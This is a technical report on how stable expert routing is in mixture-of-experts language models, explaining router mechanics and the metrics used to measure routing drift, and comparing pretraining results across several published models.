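# How stable is expert routing in mixture-of-experts models through pretraining, upcycling and post-training?

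## What does a router decide, and why would anyone want its decisions to last?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that uses only a small part of itself on each input. This report covers MoE language models, which read text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token goes through all the parameters of every layer. An MoE model has layers that contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. In each of these layers, a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of the experts.

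Mixture-of-experts models are attractive because builders can add experts, and so parameters, while keeping the computation per token about the same. The idea goes back to the early 1990s, and *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes layers with up to thousands of experts, of which only a handful run for any example. OLMoE-1B-7B is a more typical case. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) report in *OLMoE* that it has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them for each token. They also published its training data and many intermediate versions, so researchers often use it to study routing.

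For each token, the router in each MoE layer selects a short list of experts. Some people interpret these lists to understand the model, while others try to set them in advance to make the model controllable. Both groups need the lists, or at least what they stand for, to persist through further training.

### One layer, step by step

By the time a token reaches an MoE layer, the model has turned it into a hidden state. This vector, or long list of numbers, represents the token and the information that earlier layers have added from the surrounding text.

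1. The router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one score per expert.
2. A softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.
3. The router keeps the k experts with the highest numbers (top-k selection). This set of k experts is the token's *assignment* at that layer.
4. Each chosen expert, usually a feed-forward block, processes the hidden state.
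5. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by that expert's number from step 2, its *gate weight*, and adds up the results.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, write this as

$$h(x) = W_r x, \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{\exp\big(h_i(x)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(h_j(x)\big)}$$

for the scores and gate weights, and

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

for the weighted sum in the last step.

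Here x is the hidden state, N is the number of experts in the layer, and W_r is the router's matrix. Expert i has score h_i(x) and gate weight p_i(x). 𝒯 is the set of k chosen experts, E_i(x) is expert i's output, and y is the layer's output.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the scores for some token are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 2 run, and the output is 0.64 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.24 times that of expert 2. Expert 3 contributes nothing, and would still contribute nothing if its score were 0.99, just below expert 2's.

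Real layers are larger. OLMoE-1B-7B picks 8 of 64 experts for each token, which allows more than four billion different assignments per layer. *Router Prior Bias* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 expert choices per token.

Designs vary. *Grouter* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that selects experts first and then normalizes over only their scores, which would make the gate weights in the example above 0.73 and 0.27. Some models replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score independently. Some add shared experts that process every token regardless of the router's choices.

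Top-k selection is discrete and provides no gradient, so, as the formula in Fedus et al. implies, the training signal has to reach the router through the gate weights. If an expert's output helped the prediction, training tends to raise its gate weight, and with it the score that got the expert selected. The scores also depend on x, which depends on every layer below, so an assignment can change even if the router's own matrix stays the same.

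### Keeping all the experts in use

Without countermeasures, routing tends to collapse onto a few experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early gets more training, improves faster and draws still more tokens. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model this way, its first MoE layer initially sent every token to one expert. A second expert eventually took some of the load, but the others stayed almost unused while still occupying memory.

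Hardware is another reason for builders to care about routing. They often spread the experts over several processors, so one overloaded expert delays the rest. In Switch Transformers, each expert accepts only a fixed number of tokens per batch (the text the model processes in one training step), and tokens over the limit skip the layer.

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty that training minimizes along with the error in predicting text. For a router that picks one expert per token, Fedus and colleagues define it as

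$$L_{\text{LB}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i$$

where f_i is the fraction of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average of p_i(x) over the batch. The total loss is the prediction loss plus α times L_LB, with α commonly at 0.01. That value is large enough to balance the load and small enough not to drown out the main objective. With four experts and a perfectly even split, L_LB is 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If the router sends everything to one expert with full confidence, L_LB is 4.

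The product includes both quantities, although they are nearly redundant, because only P_i has a useful gradient. f_i is a count, and a tiny change to the scores normally leaves it unchanged. In the product, f_i sets how strongly training pushes down the probability of expert i, with a stronger push for busier experts.

The loss constrains only totals, so L_LB would not change if two experts swapped all their tokens and probabilities. Balancing keeps every expert in use without tying any expert to a particular kind of text.

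The load-balancing loss may even work against distinct roles for experts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that a small batch may contain text on only a few subjects, and the loss still rewards the router for spreading those tokens over all the experts. A batch of mostly computer code would then push the router to send code to every expert. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) met the same conflict in *EMO* when they wanted each document to stay within a limited group of experts. They addressed it by computing the balance over many more documents at once.

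### The stages of training

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a body of text (5.1 trillion tokens for OLMoE-1B-7B). It usually starts from random parameters, but some builders start from a trained dense model and copy its feed-forward blocks into experts, which is called sparse upcycling. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of all the model's parameters at one point in training. The OLMoE team released a checkpoint for every 5,000 steps, so anyone can compare the router early in training with the router later on.

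Post-training is the training that comes afterwards. In *supervised fine-tuning*, or instruction tuning, the model trains on example prompts with good answers. *Preference tuning* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In *reinforcement-learning post-training*, the model writes answers, a grader such as another model or a program that checks a mathematical result scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

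At the start of pretraining from scratch, the router has no structure to lose. By the start of post-training, Lee and colleagues argue, it already favours some experts for some inputs and has formed recurring groups of experts that it selects together. A load-balancing loss, which pushes towards uniform use of the experts, then works against structure learned in pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues, among others, leave this loss out of post-training.

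*StableMoE* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term *routing fluctuation* for the problem that the same input may go to different experts as training goes on. The sections below use that term for pretraining, and *routing drift* for changes between a finished model and the same model after further training.

### Roles that emerge and roles that builders assign

Specialization is an expert's tendency to handle some kinds of input more than others. It can show in which tokens the router sends to the expert, in what the expert does with them, or in both. Nobody assigns specialties to the experts in a standard MoE model. Any division of labour emerges from training, which rewards good predictions and an even load across experts.

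Researchers disagree about what experts specialize in. Muennighoff and colleagues measure the share of a domain's tokens, or of a given word's occurrences, that goes to each expert. In one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, they find an expert for family words such as "daughter" and "husband", and another for geographic names. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, prefer narrower descriptions. They describe an expert as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language of much scientific work, rather than as handling scientific writing in general.

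Lasy and colleagues doubt that a single description can capture what an expert does. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so several of them must share an expert. They argue that training favors grouping unlike ones, because two unrelated topics seldom occur at the same moment and one expert can serve both with little interference. Load balancing over small batches favors this too. If they are right, a label like "this expert handles code" can be wrong, or at least badly incomplete, even for the checkpoint it came from.

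Designed specialization starts from the other end. The builders choose the roles first and use data, labels, losses or routing constraints to bring them about. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, offer the plainest case. They turn each layer of a pretrained dense model into four experts, and name these after brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. (Their experts are copies of the whole layer, attention included, where most MoE models multiply only the feed-forward block.) GPT-4o labelled every sentence in about 3,000 worked reasoning examples with one of the four names. Training then has three steps:

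- The experts train alone, and the labels determine which expert gets which token.
- The experts stay fixed while the router learns to choose among them.
- The whole model trains on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples, with the router and not the labels in charge.

A builder can also fix the choice by rule. In *DivMoE*, Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026) train four copies of a dense model, one each on mathematics, code, science and commonsense text, then split each copy's feed-forward blocks in two to get eight experts in four domain groups. Each token goes to two experts, which must come from different groups, so every token in a line of Python draws on two domains. The rule doesn't set the gate weights, so the code expert can still dominate the weighted sum of the two experts' outputs.

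Wang and colleagues object to fixing experts' roles in advance because domain labels are hard to get for a whole pretraining corpus, are often ambiguous, and build in human bias. In EMO, the router chooses experts for all of a document's tokens from one shared pool, for example 32 of the 128 experts, and different documents may use different pools. This design shapes how experts group together, but what each group specializes in emerges without being assigned.

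The distinction matters for stability because we can check a later model against the stated intention for a designed role, but only against an earlier observation for an emergent one.

### What an interpreter stands to lose

Labels for emergent roles come from finished models. Herbst and colleagues give a language model the 20 passages in which an expert contributes most strongly, along with the words the expert promotes, and the model writes a one-sentence description. A second language model tests the description on 20 further passages, half of which activated the expert and half its neighbours.

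All of this happens at one checkpoint. Suppose the procedure finds that expert 12 in layer 9 handles code. Nothing in the training objective ties code to that position in the list of experts. After more training, the router may send code elsewhere, or it may still send code to expert 12, which now does something different with it. An auditor who watches that expert to detect when the model is writing code would then be watching the wrong thing, and an engineer who removes it to suppress the ability would be removing the wrong thing, and neither would get a warning.

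Herbst and colleagues advise treating labels as tentative summaries, since a short description can hide dependence on the prompt, quirks of the dataset or interactions between experts. They recommend tests such as removing the expert or trying unfamiliar text. These are good tests of a label at the current checkpoint, but they can't show whether it will still hold at the next one.

People who train models also want steady routing, because an expert whose tokens keep changing has what Xu and colleagues call a "moving target". But a router that cannot change cannot correct a poor early division of work among experts, and Lee and colleagues note that freezing the router limits how far a model can adapt to new data.

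### Three things that can change

The layer outputs y = Σ p_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the chosen set of experts 𝒯. Training can change the set, the gate weights p_i(x) or the experts' own computation E_i(x). People tend to say "the routing changed" or "the expert changed" without specifying which of these they mean.

A router can keep choosing the same experts while their gate weights change. In the four-expert example, if the score of expert 1 rises from 2 to 3, experts 1 and 2 still run, but their gate weights go from 0.64 and 0.24 to 0.83 and 0.11, so expert 2's weight falls by more than half. Comparing only which experts were chosen would show no change. Designers can also separate the choice from the weighting deliberately. In the second phase of StableMoE, Dai and colleagues use a frozen router to pick the expert but compute the gate weight from a score that continues to change during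 training.

An expert's computation can change even when the router is stable, because the expert's own parameters keep training. Selection is also a poor measure of how much an expert contributes. Herbst and colleagues point out that a chosen expert may return a vector close to zero, so they measure its contribution as the gate weight times the length of its output vector. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate the contribution of each neuron inside an expert as the product of the expert's gate weight, the neuron's activation and the vector through which the neuron writes to the output. An expert's overall importance could stay the same while different neurons come to account for it.

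Conversely, a token's assignment can change while the computation applied to it stays the same. Right after sparse upcycling with plain copies, all the experts in a layer are identical, so sending a token to a different one changes the output only to the extent that the gate weight differs. Evidence that choice, weighting or computation is stable is therefore not evidence that the others are, and the following sections treat the three separately.

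## How is the stability of routing measured?

Most measures of routing stability start by running the same text through two checkpoints and recording, at each MoE layer, the k experts that the router picks for each token. The text must be the same because a token's hidden state depends on its context. *On DeepSeekMoE* (Nguyen, Doan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses running text rather than isolated tokens. For its models with six routed and two shared experts per token, it compares only the six routed experts, because counting the shared ones would guarantee 25% agreement whatever the router did.

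### Overlap, Jaccard similarity and exact match

Let A be a token's assignment at one checkpoint and B its assignment at another. Three common measures of their agreement are

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}, \qquad \text{Jaccard similarity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{exact match} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A = B\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Researchers then average each measure over tokens. Suppose a layer picks 8 of 64 experts, as in OLMoE-1B-7B, and training replaces one of the eight experts chosen for a token. The old and new sets share seven experts, so the overlap is 7/8, or 87.5%. Together they contain nine different experts, so the Jaccard similarity is 7/9, or 77.8%. The exact match is zero because the sets differ.

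| Experts replaced, out of 8 | Overlap | Jaccard similarity | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 87.5% | 77.8% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Some papers report the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, use it to study models stored at lower numerical precision, and they warn that it depends on k. Replacing one expert gives a distance of 2/(k+1), which is 0.222 when k is 8 but 0.286 when k is 6, so a model that picks fewer experts seems to drift more after the same replacement. They also count replaced experts per token, which is k times (1 − overlap). In one comparison, switching to this count reversed the ranking of OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

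An average overlap doesn't show how the changes are spread over tokens, so it helps to have the exact-match rate as well. When each token is routed to eight experts, an overlap of 90% means that 0.8 experts per token were replaced on average. If every affected token lost one expert, 80% of tokens would be affected and the exact-match rate would be 20%. If every affected token lost all eight, the rate would be 90%.

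All three measures ignore the ranking of experts within the set. Comparing shorter lists than the model uses can recover some of this information. *FLAME-MoE* (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025) compares the top 1, 2, 4 and 8 experts. If a token keeps the same eight experts but its first and second swap places, agreement is complete for the top 8 and zero for the top 1.

### Correcting for chance

Two routers that picked experts at random would still agree sometimes. If each picks k of N experts uniformly, the expected overlap is k/N. For OLMoE-1B-7B that is 12.5% for the full set of eight and 1.6% for the top expert alone, as Muennighoff and colleagues note. To see how far an observed overlap lies between chance and identity, one can rescale it:

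$$\text{corrected overlap} = \frac{\text{overlap} - k/N}{1 - k/N}$$

If chance overlap is 12.5%, correcting for it turns a measured overlap of 60% into (0.60 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125), or about 0.54. Routing is then about 54% of the way from chance to identical routing. For a model that picks 2 of 8 experts, chance overlap is 25%, and the same 60% is only 47% of the way. Raw percentages therefore can't be compared directly between models with different numbers of experts.

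The k/N baseline also assumes that the router uses all experts equally. If expert i is selected for a fraction q_i of tokens at both checkpoints, two unrelated routings overlap by (1/k) Σ q_i² on average. If 16 of the 64 experts receive half of all assignments, chance agreement rises from 12.5% to 16.7% because both routers select the same experts more often.

### Following assignments through training

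With more than two checkpoints, researchers have to decide which ones to compare. Dai and colleagues worked with BASE Layer, an earlier design that sends each token to a single expert. They defined a token's *last fluctuation step* as the last step at which its expert differs from its final one:

$$\text{last fluctuation step}_i = \max\{\, t : a_i^{(t)} \neq a_i^{(T)} \,\}$$

Here a_i^(t) is the expert assigned to token i at step t, and T is the final step. The paper then plots the share of tokens that had settled by each point in training.

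The measure gives the time of the last difference but not the number of changes. A token that moved once, late in training, gets the same value as one that moved a hundred times, if their last moves came at the same point. A token that flips at random between two almost equal experts will also nearly always count as unsettled until late in training, because the chance that it matches its final choice at all of the five preceding checkpoints is 1 in 32. The definition also assumes one expert per token. With eight, it would have to specify whether replacing the least important one counts as a fluctuation.

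*Router saturation*, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced, is the average overlap with the final checkpoint:

$$\text{saturation}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|A_i^{(t)} \cap A_i^{(T)}|}{k}$$

where n is the number of tokens and A_i^(t) is token i's assignment at checkpoint t. A saturation of 60% with k at 8 means that 4.8 of a token's eight experts match on average, which is very different from 60% of tokens having their final set.

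Saturation depends on where training stopped. It reaches 100% at the final checkpoint by definition, so a rising curve isn't evidence that the router is settling. Suppose a router picks 8 of 64 experts and always replaces 5% of its choices at random between one checkpoint and the next. Its saturation would be about 61% ten checkpoints before the end and would climb smoothly to 100%. If training continued for another ten checkpoints, the checkpoint that previously scored 100% would score about 61%.

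This makes saturation hard to compare across models. The largest FLAME-MoE model trained on 23.1 billion tokens and OLMoE-1B-7B on 5.1 trillion, so "halfway through training" means very different amounts of training. Both runs also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, towards the end, and this probably makes the last checkpoints more similar to one another than they would have been if the rate had stayed high.

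The alternative is to compare each checkpoint with the next. Nguyen and colleagues call the fraction of experts that differ the *router change rate*:

$$\text{change rate}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|A_i^{(t+1)} \setminus A_i^{(t)}|}{k}$$

The numerator counts experts in the new assignment that were not in the old one, so the change rate is 1 minus the overlap of adjacent checkpoints. It needs no final checkpoint, and for the imaginary router above it would correctly stay at 5%. But it depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, and it doesn't show whether changes accumulate or reverse, so a low rate can add up to a large change and a token with a high rate can end up back at its original experts.

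The first layer in Nguyen and colleagues' 679-million-parameter models shows why both measures are useful. It approaches its final assignments much more slowly than the other layers, but its change rate differs only modestly from theirs. One explanation may be that its changes accumulate while more of the changes in other layers cancel out, although the two curves alone don't establish this.

### How much can one flip matter?

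Every measure so far counts each replaced expert equally. If a router picks two of four experts, and their scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.48 and 0.3, experts 1 and 2 run. If expert 3's score then rises by 0.03, to 1.51, expert 3 replaces expert 2.

Shifting all four scores by 0.03 would not have changed the routing. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that a common shift affects neither the top-k choice nor the softmax. A flip depends on the gap between the scores of the last chosen expert and the first rejected one, which is only 0.02 here.

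Expert 2, the one that was replaced, had e^1.5/(e^2.0 + e^1.5), or about 38%, of the weight on the two chosen experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B rescales the weights of its chosen experts to add up to 1, so expert 2's gate weight would be 0.38 in a model of that kind. OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite don't rescale, so it would be about 0.25 in a model like those.

The last-ranked expert usually matters less when a model chooses eight experts than when it chooses two. Its weight can't exceed that of any expert ranked above it, so the eighth expert has at most one eighth of the total, while the second of two can have up to half. The eighth expert often has less than an eighth. For example, if the eight scores fall from 2.0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.2, it has 5.6% of the weight. The last expert is also the most likely to be replaced, because a small change in score rarely lifts an unchosen expert past several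 chosen ones. Sakthivel and colleagues found that the changes caused by lower precision were overwhelmingly at the eighth and ninth ranks. However, an expert with a small weight can still matter if its output is unusually large.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in gate weight, after rescaling the chosen experts' weights to add up to 1. In the flip above, it is 0.38. Unlike overlap, it also changes when weight shifts between experts that both stay in the set.

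Even total variation covers only the router's side of the layer. If two experts would return almost the same vector for a token, exchanging them hardly matters. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, therefore measure the change in the layer's output. They run one model twice on the same question, with and without a worked example in the prompt, and split the difference in the routed output exactly in two:

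$$y' - y = \underbrace{\sum_j (p'_j - p_j)\,E_j(x)}_{\text{gates move, content fixed}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j p'_j\,\big(E_j(x') - E_j(x)\big)}_{\text{content moves, gates fixed}}$$

The prime marks the second run, and p_j is zero for experts that the router did not choose. The first sum is the part that comes from routing. Computing it requires running the newly chosen experts on the old hidden state, which the model never did. The split isn't unique, because one could equally hold the content at x′ in the first sum, which would change both parts somewhat.

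Caruzzo and colleagues keep all parameters fixed. Between two checkpoints, the experts also change, so E_j(x′) in the second sum becomes E′_j(x′), and the sum mixes the effects of new inputs and new expert parameters. One more step of the same kind, in which the new expert processes the old hidden state, separates the two effects.

### What averages over tokens conceal

Some studies report how busy each expert is instead of where each token goes. Nguyen and colleagues use Jain's fairness index,

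$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\right)^2}{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^2}$$

where r_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i. It equals 1 when all experts are equally busy and 1/N when one expert does everything.

Jain's index, like the load-balancing loss, depends only on each expert's total load, so it can stay the same even if every token moves to a different expert. Suppose a layer with four experts sends nouns to expert 1, verbs to expert 2, numbers to expert 3 and punctuation to expert 4, and each group makes up a quarter of the text. Later it sends nouns to expert 2, verbs to expert 3, numbers to expert 4 and punctuation to expert 1. Jain's index is 1 both times, but the overlap between the old and new assignments is zero.

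The same limit applies to some of the evidence about post-training. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the load-balancing loss of OLMoE-1B-7B on its instruction-tuning data and found 12.22 before tuning and 12.16 after. The experts were about as evenly loaded as before, but individual tokens could still have gone to different experts.

Zhou and colleagues track importance instead of load. They sum the squared size of each neuron's contribution over all tokens of a domain, take the square root, and add up the results within each expert. They then rank the experts in a layer at two adjacent checkpoints and compute Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

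$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the change in expert i's rank. A value of 1 means the order is unchanged. If the top two of four experts change places, ρ is 0.8.

This measure includes gate weights and expert outputs, which set overlap leaves out. But it ignores how much experts differ in importance, so the top expert could become four times as important without changing ρ. It also sums over tokens, so tokens within a domain can swap experts without changing ρ. Zhou and colleagues applied the same correlation to individual neurons and found that their ranking kept changing even between checkpoints where at most 5% of the routing load moved. They say routing "barely moves" in these cases, which is slightly too strong because the criterion limits changes in load but not in which experts tokens are assigned to.

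### Expert numbers mean nothing across separate runs

All of these comparisons assume that "expert 12" refers to the same thing at both checkpoints. This is true within one training run, where the later expert 12 is the earlier one after further updates, but not between runs that start from different random parameters. Renumbering a layer's experts and reordering the rows of the router's matrix to match leaves the model's output unchanged, so two runs could learn the same division of labour and still show an overlap near chance.

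*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) gives the same warning about layers, since expert 12 in one layer has no connection with expert 12 in the next. Comparing separate runs would first require matching experts by the tokens they receive or the outputs they produce. Searching for the best match raises the agreement even between unrelated routers, so experts should be matched on one set of text and agreement scored on another. Two fine-tuned versions of one model don't need matching, because they inherit the same expert numbering.

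### Did the router change, or its inputs?

Since a router's scores depend on both its matrix and the hidden state, a changed assignment can come from either. To tell the two apart, one can swap one of them and hold the other. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, record the hidden states of an old and a new model on the same tokens and compute the top-k choice for all four combinations:

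- Old router with old input, which gives the original assignment.
- Old router with new input.
- New router with old input.
- New router with new input, which gives the changed assignment.

If the new input alone changes the original set of experts and the new router alone does not, the change comes from the input. If only the new router changes the set, the change comes from the router. Sometimes either is enough to change the set, and sometimes both are needed. In the flip example, expert 3 was 0.02 behind. If the new router and the new input each closed 0.015 of that gap, neither would change the assignment alone, but together they would.

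Wang, Gu and colleagues applied this method to merged models, which combine the parameters of several specialized versions of one model. They compared each merged model with those specialized versions, using three model families and two merging methods for each. Between 26.5% and 54.3% of assignments differed. Of those, 77.7% to 96.9% changed when only the input was new, and at most 1.8% changed when only the router was new. Sakthivel and colleagues found a similar split using a different method. When they kept the routers at full precision and reduced the precision of the rest of the model, about four fifths of the drift remained.

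These shares describe merging and reduced precision, and they could differ for further training. The test also covers only one layer at a time, so a change attributed to the input may still be partly due to a changed router in an earlier layer, which sent the token through different experts and so altered the hidden state. The test requires only that the swapped combination give a different assignment from the old one, even if it doesn't reproduce the new one.

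The recorded inputs must stay fixed because running the new model with the old routers installed throughout would change the hidden states reaching later layers, and the comparison would mix both causes again. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* avoids this in a model whose routers read an extra signal besides the hidden state. Its experiment weakens that signal at one router, keeps the recorded hidden state, and counts how often the chosen pair of experts changes, without passing the new choice on to later layers.

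## How much do assignments change during pretraining?

In the models that researchers have examined, more than half of the expert choices tend to match the final ones early in training, at least in the faster-settling layers, and a sizeable minority keep changing throughout. The measurements in different papers conflict much less than their conclusions, which range from the router settling almost at once to tokens changing experts until the end of training.

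### Late changes in BASE Layer

Some evidence that fluctuation lasts comes from Dai and colleagues' 2022 measurements of BASE Layer. Their base model has 12 transformer blocks and a single MoE layer in the middle, with 32 experts and one expert per token. Training ran for 60,000 steps of about 512,000 tokens each, or roughly 31 billion tokens. Every 500 steps, they checked which expert each token of a validation set went to, then computed each token's last fluctuation step, the last step at which its expert changed.

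After 20% of training, the expert assignments of 40.9% of tokens had not yet settled. The figure was 29.1% after half of training and 15.4% after 80%.

Tokens appeared to settle faster late in training, even though the learning rate was falling steadily towards zero. Between 20% and 50% of training, 11.8% of tokens settled, or about 4% per tenth of the run. Over the last fifth, the rate was nearly 8% per tenth. A likely explanation is that tokens with two nearly equal experts kept switching between them throughout, since the measure counts such tokens as unsettled until late in the run.

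In the same data, however, most tokens settled early. Although 40.9% were still unsettled after a fifth of training, the other 59.1% went to their final expert at all of the roughly 96 checks that followed.

BASE Layer also assigns tokens in an unusual way during training. An auction algorithm divides the whole batch evenly among the experts and maximizes the sum of the scores, so a token can be sent to an expert other than its highest-scoring one because another token scores higher there. If the checks also used the auction, some of the recorded changes came from competition between tokens, and the scores of the tokens that moved may have hardly changed.

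### Early settling in later models

Xue, Zheng and colleagues reported in *OpenMoE* (2024), which describes a family of open MoE models, that expert assignments settle early in pretraining. Several later papers cite this result as consistent with their own. The most detailed evidence comes from OLMoE-1B-7B. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a random 0.5% of the validation text of C4, a corpus of web pages, through four intermediate checkpoints of the model and the final one.

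At the first of these checkpoints, after 20 billion tokens, about 60% of the top-8 choices in the layers that settled fastest matched the final model's. The paper calls this point 1% of pretraining, but 20 billion out of 5.1 trillion tokens is closer to 0.4%. At 40% of pretraining, the match in the fastest-settling layers was about 80%.

Even at a saturation of 80%, an average of 1.6 of the eight experts used for each token will be different by the end of pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they conclude that after 20 billion tokens the model already uses the same eight experts for a given input as it will at the end. Corrected for chance, the 60% and 80% saturations fall to about 54% and 77%, which is still impressive for a model that had seen less than half a percent of its data at the first checkpoint.

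The expert with the highest gate weight settles more slowly than the full set of eight, so a token may keep most of its experts while a different one becomes the highest-weighted. Deeper layers settle sooner, and layer 0, the first, settles far more slowly than all the others.

Kang and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in FLAME-MoE. They trained their largest model, which has 18 layers, for 11,029 steps and saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints. Saturation rose sharply within the first few thousand steps, and by the midpoint more than 70% of expert choices in most layers matched those at the final checkpoint. Deeper layers again settled faster. FLAME-MoE's first layer is dense, so it has no routing to compare with OLMoE-1B-7B's layer 0, which settled slowly. Across the model sizes they compared, larger models settled more slowly, especially in their shallow layers.

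In FLAME-MoE, agreement is higher for the top expert than for longer lists of experts, the opposite of the OLMoE-1B-7B result. Chance can't explain the FLAME-MoE pattern, because random agreement is lower for one expert than for eight.

The pattern depends on which experts are nearly tied. Near-ties between a token's first and second experts lower only top-1 agreement, while those between the last chosen expert and the first rejected one change the set of chosen experts but not the top expert. The two models may differ in where their near-ties occur, perhaps because FLAME-MoE has two shared experts or because its run was much shorter. The published curves don't distinguish between these possibilities.

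Nguyen and colleagues provide more evidence about the effect of design because they trained four versions of a model at each of two sizes. Two versions route each token to eight of 66 experts, and two route it to six experts plus two shared ones. Within each pair, one version computes gate weights with a softmax and the other with a normalized sigmoid, whose weights add up to 1. They trained the 158-million-parameter models on 6.5 billion tokens and the 679-million-parameter models on 26.2 billion.

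After 5% of training, up to about 60% of routing choices matched those of the final checkpoint. The sigmoid versions settled faster than the softmax versions and changed less between neighbouring checkpoints, both with and without shared experts. Later layers settled sooner, and layer 0 lagged well behind, as in OLMoE-1B-7B. Shared experts narrowed the gap between layers. The speed of settling therefore depends partly on design, so a figure from one architecture may not apply to another.

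### Neighbouring checkpoints in Grouter

Xu and colleagues made a stricter comparison. They trained a 550-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, saved checkpoints at regular intervals, and ran the same batch through each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, such as those at 1 and 2 billion tokens. They counted the tokens that kept exactly the same set of experts. They also computed the cosine similarity of the router's scores, which measures how much the scores changed even when the chosen experts stayed the same.

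Both measures showed large changes early in training and much smaller ones later. In their introduction, where they argue for a fixed router, Xu and colleagues write that routing stays highly unstable even after extensive training. They describe their measurements more accurately in the appendix that presents them in detail, where they write that routing patterns gradually converge and remain stable.

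Still, exact-match figures can make a nearly stable router look unstable. If each of a token's eight experts independently had a 95% chance of being selected again at the next checkpoint, only about 66% of tokens (0.95⁸) would keep all eight.

Layer-by-layer measurements in OLMoE-1B-7B, FLAME-MoE and Nguyen and colleagues' models all suggest that routing fluctuates less in deeper layers. In Nguyen and colleagues' models, later layers had both higher saturation and lower change rates. Xu and colleagues argue the opposite, that deeper layers fluctuate more because small deviations in early layers grow as they pass through the network. They use this plausible argument to justify copying the routing of a trained model's first MoE layer.

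### Why both conclusions can be true

The table compares the assignment measurements. For BASE Layer, it shows the share of tokens that had settled, which is 100% minus the share reported above.

| Study | Model | Training tokens | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | BASE Layer, one expert per token | 31 billion | Final expert at every later check | 59.1% of tokens after 20% of training, 70.9% after 50%, 84.6% after 80% |
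| Muennighoff and colleagues | OLMoE-1B-7B, eight experts | 5.1 trillion | Overlap with final set | Up to about 60% after 0.4%, up to about 80% after 40% |
| Kang and colleagues | Largest FLAME-MoE, six routed and two shared experts | 23.1 billion | Overlap with final set | Above 70% in most layers after 50% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight models in two sizes | 6.5 or 26.2 billion | Overlap with final set | Up to about 60% after 5% |
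| Xu and colleagues | 550 million parameters | 30 billion | Identical set at neighbouring checkpoints | Low early, higher and steady later |

The first row looks much like the others when written this way, and it is even closer to them than it seems, because the share of settled tokens is a lower limit on router saturation when each token goes to one expert. Tokens that have settled on their final expert all count as matches, and so do some unsettled tokens that are temporarily assigned to theirs. BASE Layer's saturation must therefore have been at least 59.1% after 20% of training and at least 70.9% at the midpoint. If half of the unsettled tokens matched at the 20% mark, its saturation there was about 80%.

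BASE Layer's routing would count as settling early by the measure that later papers use, even though it is the standard example of fluctuating routing. Its midpoint figure is almost the same as FLAME-MoE's.

Overlap can also be converted into an estimate of complete matches. At 40% of pretraining, OLMoE-1B-7B's best layers had a saturation of about 80%. If each of the eight choices matched independently with that probability, only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of tokens would have had their complete final set. Real choices aren't independent, so the true share could be quite different. But counting only complete sets might well have made the same router look mostly unsettled at that point. The number of experts per token has a large effect on any all-or-nothing measure and a much smaller effect on overlap.

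Run length is harder to correct for. Apart from OLMoE-1B-7B, every model in the table stopped at 31 billion tokens or fewer. OLMoE-1B-7B's first measured checkpoint came after 20 billion tokens, and even in the layers that had changed least by the end of training, about 40% of the expert choices at that checkpoint differed from the final ones. FLAME-MoE's largest model finished training after about the same number of tokens, and its saturation is measured against that final checkpoint.

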